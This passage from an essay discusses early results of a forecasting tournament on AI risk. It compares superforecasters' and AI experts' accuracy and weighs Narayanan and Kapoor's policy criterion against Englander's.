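The tournament's early results give both sides some support. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers score the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Accuracy on them had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so the record doesn't yet show whose extinction forecast to believe. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat extending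 current trends.

The record doesn't support a general bias towards alarm, however. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI made on four tests, and experts in the field gave 24.6%. For a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups erred in the opposite direction from the one Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and on the kind of milestone question that the two consider suitable for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, but superforecasters did better on the novice trial and worse on AI progress, so the record doesn't justify deferring to either group in general.

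Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would help on balance even if the risk is negligible. The measure in the running example would fail that test, because it costs money and its only benefit is a lower chance of one harm. Englander asks that policies also help if the risk is high, and in that case rejecting the measure could be a serious mistake. A government considering such a measure has to take some view of the baseline risk, however poor the evidence.
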